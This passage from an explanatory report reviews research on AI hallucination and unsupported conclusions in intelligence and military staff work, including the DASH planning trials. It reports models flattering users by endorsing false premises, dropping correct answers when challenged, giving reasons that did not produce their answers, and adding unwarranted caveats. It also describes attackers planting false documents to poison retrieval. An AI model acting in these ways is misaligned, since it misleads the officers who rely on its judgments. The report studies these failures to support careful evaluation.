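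The incentive exists, but the arithmetic doesn't show how much of the problem it causes. Some evidence that it contributes comes from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which trained models with a reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely damaging performance, especially in larger models.

### Whether models can tell which answers are wrong

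In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that better incentives would be enough. To abstain on the right questions, a model needs a signal that separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Calibration doesn't provide this. A model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

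In one simulation, a well-calibrated model got 25 percent of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5 percent by abstaining, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers, or 390 of the 750 it would have given to 1,000 questions. Its confidence signal had a 71 percent chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Published methods mostly achieve 70 to 85 percent on factual questions. Even at 85 percent, the model would have to withhold about 28 percent of its correct answers.

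These figures concern models that answer from memory. A model given the right documents should do better, since it can check its answer against them. Still, the objection limits what the scoring reform can achieve. Penalties can teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low, but they can't by themselves make that confidence accurate. An intelligence staff might accept losing half the correct answers about cargoes if a person could then look up the missing ones. It could not accept this for warnings of an attack, where a missed warning may do more harm than a false one.

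### Training on human approval

Developers also train models on people's preferences, through a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

If raters dislike hedging, the model learns to hedge less. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements containing expressions of certainty. Human raters did not prefer added certainty either, but they marked down expressions of doubt. That bias is enough to cause trouble in a decision document, because deleting "possibly" turns a guess into a plain statement. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested answers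 that came with confidence scores and found that every reward model preferred high confidence.

Raters may also reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false belief. In an idealized version of the training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developers optimize for reward. Suppose a model endorses a false premise in 40 percent of its answers, and each endorsement receives one more unit of reward than a correction. With β equal to 1, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of 2.7, and the share rises to about 64 percent. A model that began at 1 percent would reach less than 3 percent, so this kind of training increases endorsement most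 when the model already gave both answers often.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing such a mistake, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts but less sycophantic on the rest, so approval training often reduces sycophancy.

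Preference training also can't be the whole cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, from pretraining to release. Every pretrained model already shifted toward an answer that the prompt suggested, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The pretrained models seldom dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but every later version did so more often, including versions trained only on example answers, before any preference training.

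In a headquarters, the first habit matters when an officer states a view in the question, and the second when the officer replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named an alternative, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. An officer who challenges a draft and gets a new answer therefore learns little about which answer the documents support.

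### How a question can supply the conclusion

The question "What weapons parts are aboard?" assumes that there are weapons parts aboard, and any list given in reply confirms that assumption. If the evidence doesn't support the assumption, a model has to reject the question to answer well, but text rarely continues that way after a request for a list. Retrieval may make this worse because a question about weapons parts tends to return passages about weapons parts, whether or not they concern this ship. Nobody has published what the analyst in the Chinese ship case asked.

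The question "What does the manifest list?" is safer because it allows an answer such as farm machinery. The analyst can then ask which entries could have a nuclear use, what ordinary uses they have, and what information would distinguish a nuclear use from an ordinary one.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, presented models with claims at five levels of pressure, from a neutral question to a demand for a written piece with evidence supporting the claim. At the top level, models that reason before answering still failed to challenge 37 to 70 percent of false claims. Staff work often involves a similar demand, such as an order to write up the case for a course of action.

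They also read the reasoning behind 240 answers that supported false claims. The reasoning contained expressions of doubt in 57 percent of cases, but the final answers still tended to be confident. A reader who sees only the finished draft would miss the doubt.

### How errors build up over several steps

Suppose the claim that a ship is carrying nuclear components depends on five steps. The manifest entry has to refer to this voyage, the translation has to be right, the part has to be the model the analyst thinks it is, that model has to be suitable for nuclear work, and the buyer has to want it for that purpose. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all five are sound is

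0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If each reasoning step has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that ten steps are all correct is about 60 percent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula as (1 − ε)^N, for N steps that each fail independently with probability ε. On the intelligence agencies' scale, 95 percent is the lower limit of "almost certain", but a conclusion that depends on five such steps is only "likely", at about 77 percent.

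The steps are often not independent. If all five rest on one informant who is reliable 95 percent of the time, they are either all sound or all unsound, and the chance that all are sound is 95 percent. If no two ever fail together, the chance is 75 percent. So when each step's true overall rate is 95 percent, dependence can't lower the result much below the 77 percent that the formula gives. The formula goes badly wrong when 95 percent is the wrong rate, for example because someone measured it on easier questions.

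*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when their context (the text they were working from) contained their earlier errors. Telling them to check their work did not fully fix this, but removing old turns from the context helped. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappeared when models reasoned before each answer, though the tasks were simple lookups and sums. An analyst who finds a mistake in a long chat would still be wise to start a new chat.

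Models sometimes recover from early mistakes. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that later steps often made up for them in arithmetic problems. The answer can then be correct even though the reasoning contains a mistake, but a decision document needs both to be sound.

Asking a model the same question several times catches only some errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes slips that vary from one attempt to the next from gaps in knowledge that affect every attempt. Taking the majority answer removes many of the slips, but it doesn't correct errors caused by gaps in knowledge. Five matching answers from one model are therefore more like five reports from one informant than reports from five separate sources.

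### What abstention and retrieval leave behind

The two main remedies work on different causes.

| Cause of the unsupported conclusion | Abstention | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The training text rarely or never contained the fact | Helps if the model's doubt tracks its errors | Helps if a document contains the fact |
| The question assumes the answer | Helps only if the model rejects the assumption | May return passages that fit the assumption |
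| The source is false or out of date | Rarely helps, since nothing prompts doubt | Delivers the bad source |
| The conclusion goes further than good evidence allows | Helps, but weaker wording is usually more useful than silence | Does not help if the model already has every document |

The third row covers Curveball's stories and the outdated database entry for the school in Minab. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes the related point that abstention alone cannot correct a model whose picture of the world is wrong.

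The last row is the hardest case. In the bridge example, a model with every document at headquarters could still infer tanks from reports of trucks. More retrieval would not stop it, because no document contains that inference. The model may still make it because the planner asked for a crossing point, other reports in the training text state such conclusions plainly, and raters have tended to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not fully solve the problem, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

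Their mathematical analysis also divides answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know", a division they call incomplete. Intelligence writing depends on the degrees of confidence in between. If the evidence supports "roughly even chance" and the model writes "very likely", the sentence is unsupported, but omitting the judgement would be the wrong remedy. Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should match its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again. This would be better than uniform confidence, but a model can give the same answer every time without evidence for it. It might conclude ten times out of ten that tanks can cross when the patrol saw only trucks.

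No theorem described here gives a rate for this kind of overreach. The bound on facts seen once doesn't apply when the facts are in the prompt, and the compounding formula needs a figure for each step, which only testing can provide.

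## Laboratory tests of models: kinds of unsupported conclusion and their frequency

Researchers have run these tests mostly on scientific papers, medical texts and web pages, which they can share openly. The table sorts the errors into eight kinds, using the example of the patrol that watched eleven loaded trucks head north across a bridge.

| Kind of error | What a model might do |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | Cite an engineers' survey that never took place |
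| Misread detail | Have the trucks heading south |
| Link that no source states | Combine the sighting with a report of a depot to the north, and conclude that the trucks were supplying the depot |
| Overbroad conclusion | Turn one night's traffic into "the enemy uses this bridge nightly" |
| Lost caveat | Drop "if the east pier is sound" from an engineer's load rating |
| Citation without support | Give a load rating and cite the patrol's message, which contains none |
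| Filled gap | Call the north bank undefended when nobody has looked |
| Reasons that did not produce the answer | Recommend the bridge for its strength, when it chose the bridge because the planner's question named it |

An error rate means little without a model name and a date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found that in early 2026 researchers were still testing GPT-4o (released in 2024) and GPT-4 (released in 2023) most often.

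### Invented facts and misread details

Current models seldom invent a source when they are given the documents. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Human researchers had already classified every article. Each tool built a database from the articles, with a supporting quotation for each article. All 201 quotations from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the articles, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. The tools then wrote literature reviews, none of which cited an article that does not exist.

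The tools were much worse at judging whether an article discussed the plume or only mentioned it. In the human database, 18 articles discussed it in substance and 84 mentioned it in passing. All three tools recognized the 18, but Codex also counted 79 percent of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77 percent and Claude Code 40 percent. An intelligence analyst would make the same mistake by treating a cable that lists a port among twenty others as a report on that port.

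The tools sometimes added details and sometimes missed them. NotebookLM recorded a prefrontal trough, a weather feature, in 33 articles where the human database had none, and Claude Code did so in 10. Codex never recorded one wrongly, but it missed six of the seven real ones. Some of these disagreements may be borderline cases, since every departure from the human database counted as an error. Even so, a reviewer who checked only the quotations would have missed nearly all of them.

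Questions about a single document seem to be easier. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, each answered 75 questions about individual research papers without hallucination or distortion. They left out a good deal, which matters if an omitted point is the reason to doubt the rest.

People also make things up when they write summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which model summaries contained fewer hallucinations than human-written summaries, though it disputes that models have solved summarization.

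A model may also misreport a document that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a version of Claude Sonnet reported claims as written for 99 percent of documents that agreed with accepted views but only 67 percent of those that conflicted with them. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rate for conflicting documents fell to 10 percent, partly because it often treated them as parodies or thought experiments. An analyst who asks for a summary of an enemy directive needs to know what the directive orders before deciding whether it is genuine.

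### Links that no source states

Suppose separate exercises have shown that jamming, drones and night movement each reduce losses. A model that concludes that all three together will reduce losses further has no source for that conclusion.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found this pattern in research reports with citations from seven AI systems. One report claimed that combining three techniques for making models run more efficiently would prevent long response times. Its sources showed that each technique could help in particular settings, but no source had tested the three together, and each technique could also add delays.

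The researchers grouped this error with several others under "smoothing", in which a model combines uneven evidence into a conclusion that is too decisive. They did not count the invented links separately, but they noticed that smoothing was more pronounced when a model was asked which of two approaches was more promising, since such a question presupposes a winner. Staffs ask models to compare courses of action in much the same way.

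### Conclusions broader than the evidence

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the best-known test of overbroad conclusions. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the summaries turned findings about the people studied into claims about everyone like them, changed results from past to present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations. In one trial, two specified doses of a diabetes drug had improved young patients' blood sugar over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as effective and safe for young people with the disease.

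Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it reduced them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero cut the odds by 76 percent.

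Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the model summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the experts'. If 30 percent of expert summaries contained one, for example, about 68 percent of model summaries would. Less specialized writers, such as university press officers, might have done worse than these experts.

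The study measured changes in scope but did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader version. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted as broadening, even where a reader might think the present tense fair. The percentages therefore show how often a model went further than its source, not how often its conclusions were unsupported. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, models rated general conclusions of this kind more highly than laypeople or experts did, which may help explain why they write so many.

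Singha Roy and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for current models. Their software extracted each report's main conclusions and searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The ranges below, from results published in October 2026, cover four sets of research questions.

| System | Materially overstated (score 3 to 5) | Severely overstated (score 4 or 5) |
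|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

These shares may be too high. Two people scored 73 of the claims by hand, and one of them agreed with the scoring model on only 62 percent of the claims it had marked 3 or above. If that ratio held for GPT-5.6 Sol, its share would fall to about 16 percent, before adding any overstatements the scoring model missed. But the two people gave identical scores to only 58 percent of the claims, so some of the disagreement comes from how hard the claims are to judge.

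In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee suggested Claude for scientific summaries because it stayed closest to its sources, but OpenAI's models did better here. The two tests are too different to show that Claude got worse, but a staff shouldn't choose a model based on last year's results.

Models can also exaggerate how much earlier work has settled. For example, an officer who asks whether anyone has already assessed a threat may be told that an old report nearly covers it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, after removing those papers from the search results. The models described an earlier paper as nearly answering one of the questions in 43 cases, and were wrong in 34 of them. When asked separately to check the earlier papers, the models rejected 31 of these 34 claims, so they could usually recognize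 the overstatements they had made.

### Lost caveats and inflated certainty

Models omit some caveats because they are not given the text that contains them. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a model to score how strongly articles stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to state the result more strongly than discussion sections did. A planner's model that is given only the summary page of an engineering survey could miss caveats in the same way.

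Research systems often read even less than an abstract. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna worked almost entirely from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph.

The researchers then supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Together, the two changes cut Luna's share of materially overstated conclusions from 29 to 12 percent and Sonnet 5's from 61 to 25 percent. Either change alone did much less. The main conclusion often stayed the same, but the models dropped words such as "definitively" and restored limitations. This instruction was more specific than those that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, and it worked best when the models had the documents they needed to follow it.

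However, instructions don't always prevent unsupported conclusions. Al Kalbani and colleagues told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus".

Every summary leaves something out. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that what matters is whether the reader can recover the missing context. If a commander's brief omits the condition about the east pier but cites the survey page that contains it, someone can still find it.

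### What models mean by "likely"

Probability words are another source of error because a model and an officer may attach different numbers to them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, to give each of eleven such expressions a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

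The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People disagree widely about that word, and the US intelligence directive leaves it out of both its approved sets of terms.

The experiment tested words on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, in which models gave the same word a higher probability when it described a statement they treated as true. People showed this bias too, but much less strongly. A model reading an intelligence report could therefore give "likely" a higher probability when it describes an attack that everyone expects than when it describes a surprising one.

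A model's "likely" answers may not be right as often as the word suggests. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings for 115 expressions of uncertainty, then used them to predict which of a model's answers were correct. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but they were worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Although both models are now old, the result is a reason to test how a model uses these words before relying on them.

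### Too much caution

A model can also weaken a conclusion that the evidence does support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra added qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph at a rate of 0.3 to 1.3 per 100 words, depending on the type of paragraph. The human originals contained at most 0.11 per 100 words. Astra also softened 38 percent of the original claims and retracted 8 percent, while no other model retracted more than 1 percent.

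The retractions were often right. Two doctoral students compared the full papers with the changes Astra made under a version of the prompt that mentioned reviewers' likely concerns. They agreed that 28 of its 48 changes to claims were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students agreed that, of 60 qualifications from Astra and two other models, 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

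Whether the models added unfounded doubts depended on the wording of the request, and none did when asked only to polish the text. A staff officer who asks for an estimate that can withstand the commander's questions may get one whose main judgment is hard to find.

### Citations that do not support their sentences

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports from 14 models. For the leading models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the sentence that cited it in only 39 percent of cases for GPT-5 Mini, 48 percent for GPT-5.4 and 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer.

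Citation support worsened when models were allowed more searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 to 17 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. A long list of references therefore doesn't show an officer that the model used them carefully.

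The grading was strict, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had none, and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures from a 2025 benchmark, ranging from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The two sets of figures come from different questions and grading, so they can't show whether citations have improved or worsened.

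Evidence for a claim can exist even when the citation is bad. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested answers to clinical questions in which models attached quotations from reference texts. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37 percent of its claims. When a second model searched the sections that Opus had read, the share with full support rose to 85 percent. For GPT-5.4 and two smaller OpenAI models, the share after this search was above 92 percent. So for roughly half of Opus's claims, full support existed, but a reader who checked only the quotation would not have found all of it.

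Citations can also be wrong or missing when several models work on one report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that an accounting firm's investment in AI equaled about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income. The cited source did not contain the percentage, which came from two other documents that the model had read but not cited. In another case, a coordinating model paraphrased another model's note and dropped its citation. If one model drafts the intelligence report and another turns it into a planning brief, the citation to the patrol's message could be replaced or lost in the same way.

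### Gaps filled instead of reported

The patrol's message does not mention the north bank, so a careful writer would report that nobody has looked there. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tested how models handle such gaps by having them write about particular days in a real person's life. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 received a template, some example days and a quotation for the day in question, but no record of what had happened. Raters compared the results with the documented record and found that both models had failed on all 60 days.

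GPT-5.4 then received excerpts from the person's records, with instructions to use only corroborated material and to indicate when it lacked the information to answer. It still failed on 50 of the 60 days, or 83 percent.

The task made failure likely, because a model given a template for a scene tends to supply one. This rate would greatly overestimate failures on ordinary questions about a document. But military forms also require content whether or not anyone has it. A section on enemy reserves is expected to contain a paragraph about them, and leaving it blank looks like unfinished work.

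### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A model's explanation of a recommendation is also generated text, and it may not describe what caused the recommendation. One way to check is to change something that should not matter and see whether the recommendation changes.

In one such experiment, Zyskind gave models unanswered research questions, each with four related papers, then replaced only the closest paper with one that merely shared its topic. After the swap, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that hedged about whether the question was still open fell from 70 to 18 percent. Yet when Astra gave a separate yes-or-no judgment, it classed only 5 percent of the questions as already studied, both before and after the swap. The closest paper had changed how Astra described the question but not its judgment.

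On the 40 questions from newly accepted papers, Astra judged 98 percent to be open when it had to choose, but said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between these two rates. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge better but had larger gaps. An officer who reads only a model's prose may therefore get a different impression of whether a question is open than the model would give if it had to choose.

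Citations have a similar weakness. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that used retrieval. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement had come from the cited passage. These experiments show that stated reasons can differ from real causes, but they don't establish how often this happens in general.

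### Planted and deceptive sources

An adversary who expects a headquarters to use retrieval has a reason to plant false material, like Curveball's stories, where its software will find it. Singha Roy and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others showing that a single misleading document can produce false conclusions in a finished report. Checking citation support does not protect against this, because every sentence may match its source.

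Honest mistakes can have the same effect. One tool in the Spanish plume study described the plume as warm and moist, but the original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles made the same mistake, so a reader who checked the tool's description against them could have found support for it.

A model that treats surprising documents as unreliable, as Claude Sonnet did in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, might reject some planted lies. But Claude Sonnet also treated correct but counterintuitive claims as unreliable, so such a model could reject a genuine warning of a surprise attack.

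There is little evidence on how AI intelligence tools cope with deception. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for intelligence work with publicly available material. Researchers had documented several ways to contaminate such material but had tested the AI agents only under benign conditions.

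### What the tests leave out

More than 20 of those 74 studies raised concerns about hallucination, but only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system. That rate was 4 percent, under favorable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. Palmieri and colleagues also found no shared benchmark for comparing systems.

Whether models do better than people can depend on the task. On a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72 percent. In a more realistic test, models had to sort through incoming reports, search for context and write up their findings. None described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept.

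No public test uses classified documents, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Patrol messages and intercepts are often shorter and more uniform than scientific papers, which might make them easier to summarize. But they also contain fragments, code names and contradictions, often with no fuller version to consult. Singha Roy and colleagues tested how models handle conflicting evidence, but their sources were published works, which mostly describe their methods and limitations, unlike intercepted conversations.

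The most important military judgments cannot be checked against the facts when they are made. A grader can look up whether an article mentions a prefrontal trough, but not whether an enemy commander intends to cross a river next week. The grader can still assess whether the evidence supports the judgment, but competent people will sometimes disagree, as the two who scored overstated claims often did.

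## Military trials of AI-assisted staff work

Armed forces have begun to test AI on staff work, including operation orders and war games. Most of these trials measured how fast the AI produced a plan and how good officers thought it was. None of the trials published how many of the AI's conclusions the source documents supported.

### Two students against fourteen

The trial closest to ordinary staff work took place at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers. Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a major studying there, described it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The task was mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require, what the enemy and the ground are like, and what it doesn't yet know. Planners then use this analysis to draft courses of action, so an unsupported conclusion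 in it can affect every plan.

Fourteen students did the analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents (language models, each with its own instructions and documents) on Palantir's Vantage platform. The 14 took about 5 hours, although the times Weist and Kepley list for each part add up to 5.5. The pair took 2 hours, with an hour spent setting up the agents and an hour generating the products. The larger group therefore used about 70 person-hours, compared with 4 for the pair.

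Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one. The rating rose to 90 percent when they excluded the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. The intelligence section scored only 30 percent when its missing graphics were counted. Some of the AI team's text was better than the students', especially the problem and mission statements, which were clearer and shorter.

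The score measures resemblance to the human products, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. If the 14 students had assumed without evidence that a bridge would carry tanks, an AI brief would have gained marks for making the same assumption and lost marks for correctly reporting that nobody had checked the bridge. Weist and Kepley do not explain how they arrived at the percentages, and they do not report checking either brief against the orders claim by claim. They credit the AI with exposing hidden assumptions, which would bear directly on whether conclusions were supported, but they give no example.

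The trial had only one brief from each side, so it also can't separate the effect of the agents from differences in the students' abilities. The agents ran on equivalents of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a newer model might do better.

The college had already used AI in a war game in November 2025. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the AI raised the students' throughput and led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, an AI agent also uncovered blind spots in the students' courses of action. But a reported blind spot is itself a conclusion that somebody has to check against the scenario before counting it as a success.

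### What each agent could read

The two students in the mission analysis trial arranged four agents in a chain.

| Agent | What it read | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All the scenario documents, doctrine and the commander's guidance | Running estimates, tasks, facts, assumptions and risks |
| Intelligence | The base order, its intelligence annex and doctrine | Terrain, enemy situation and intelligence gaps |
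| Combined | The first two agents' products | Timeline, problem and mission statements, and criteria for comparing courses of action |
| Brief | The other agents' products | The slides |

The agent that wrote the slides never saw the original orders. Suppose an annex to the order rates a bridge at 80 tons "if the east pier is sound", and the first agent writes that the bridge carries 80 tons. The last agent, which writes the slides, can copy that sentence perfectly. A reviewer who compares the slide with the running estimate will find that they agree, because both omit the condition, which appears only in the annex.

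Human staffs lose conditions in the same way, but in a room of 14 people, several have read the order and can object when a slide misstates it. A chain of agents needs a substitute for this check. The first agent could attach the order's paragraph number to each claim, later agents could pass the number on, and the last agent could check each claim against that paragraph.

Errors that pass from one AI tool to the next become a bigger problem when the tools come from different companies. In May 2026, the US Air Force combined three kinds of AI tool in one workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The first identified objects in incoming data, the second matched them with suitable weapons or other capabilities, and the third generated courses of action. If the first tool labeled a fishing boat as a missile boat, the second could choose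 the right weapon for a missile boat and the third could write a workable plan to sink it. An officer who checked only the plan would miss the labeling error. The Air Force reported that the experiment led to faster decisions before it had finished analyzing the data.

### How many machine-made plans would work

The joined-up experiment grew out of a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams build planning tools and military crews test them in simulated battles. Two rounds in 2025 produced the best-known figures on AI planning.

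| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapon systems to targets | Generate courses of action for wider problems |
| Human crews | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Valid human options | No percentage published | 48% |
| Valid AI options | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

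Officials seemed to disagree about DASH-2. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was on par with humans in accuracy. Days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* called the errors hallucinations in its headline, but choosing the wrong sensor is a planning error and need not involve an invented fact.

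The two statements are compatible, because human crews also produce plans that won't work. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the software's error rates were similar to those of people. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund projected that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Without a percentage for human crews, nobody outside the Air Force can check his comparison of the software with people.

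The error rate matters more when a tool produces many solutions. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of each 300 would be unusable. A crew wouldn't read all 300, since the tools ranked them, so the useful figure would be the error rate among the top few, which the Air Force has not published.

DASH-3's apparent large improvement may be overstated, because the task was different and 97 percent was the best tool's score. Seven teams took part, according to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans judged. One American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions".

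The human score of 48 percent is also unusually low because the organizers deliberately put crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and they often forgot or misremembered it. The developers of the best tool had reorganized the same material so that their software could use it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations. The result is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people at recalling new data, but much weaker evidence that it can beat experienced planners on familiar problems.

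DASH-3 may also have missed the type of error that General Claude described. The simulation could not fully model weather, so the organizers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. A tool that ignored how cloud affects a sensor might therefore have scored no worse.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many outputs they checked. If 5 percent of a tool's plans contained hallucinations, the chance of finding none in 60 randomly chosen plans would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. Finding none in 60 plans would therefore make a rate much above 5 percent unlikely, but a rate of 2 or 3 percent could easily go unnoticed. This assumes that the monitors would recognize every hallucination they saw.

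Judging a plan's viability comes closer to testing its support than judging its resemblance does, because judges have to compare the plan with the facts of the scenario. But a plan that sent aircraft to refuel at a base could count as viable even if the tool had only assumed that the base had fuel, as long as it did. DASH-3 would have been a good setting for testing support, because the crews and the tools had the same 20 or so pages, and a judge could have checked every claim against them.

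The Air Force did not name the companies or specify which tools used language models, so these figures may apply to planning software more generally. A more recent DASH event led to claims about workload and teamwork, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no validity figures for it.

### An assistant that took attention from the task

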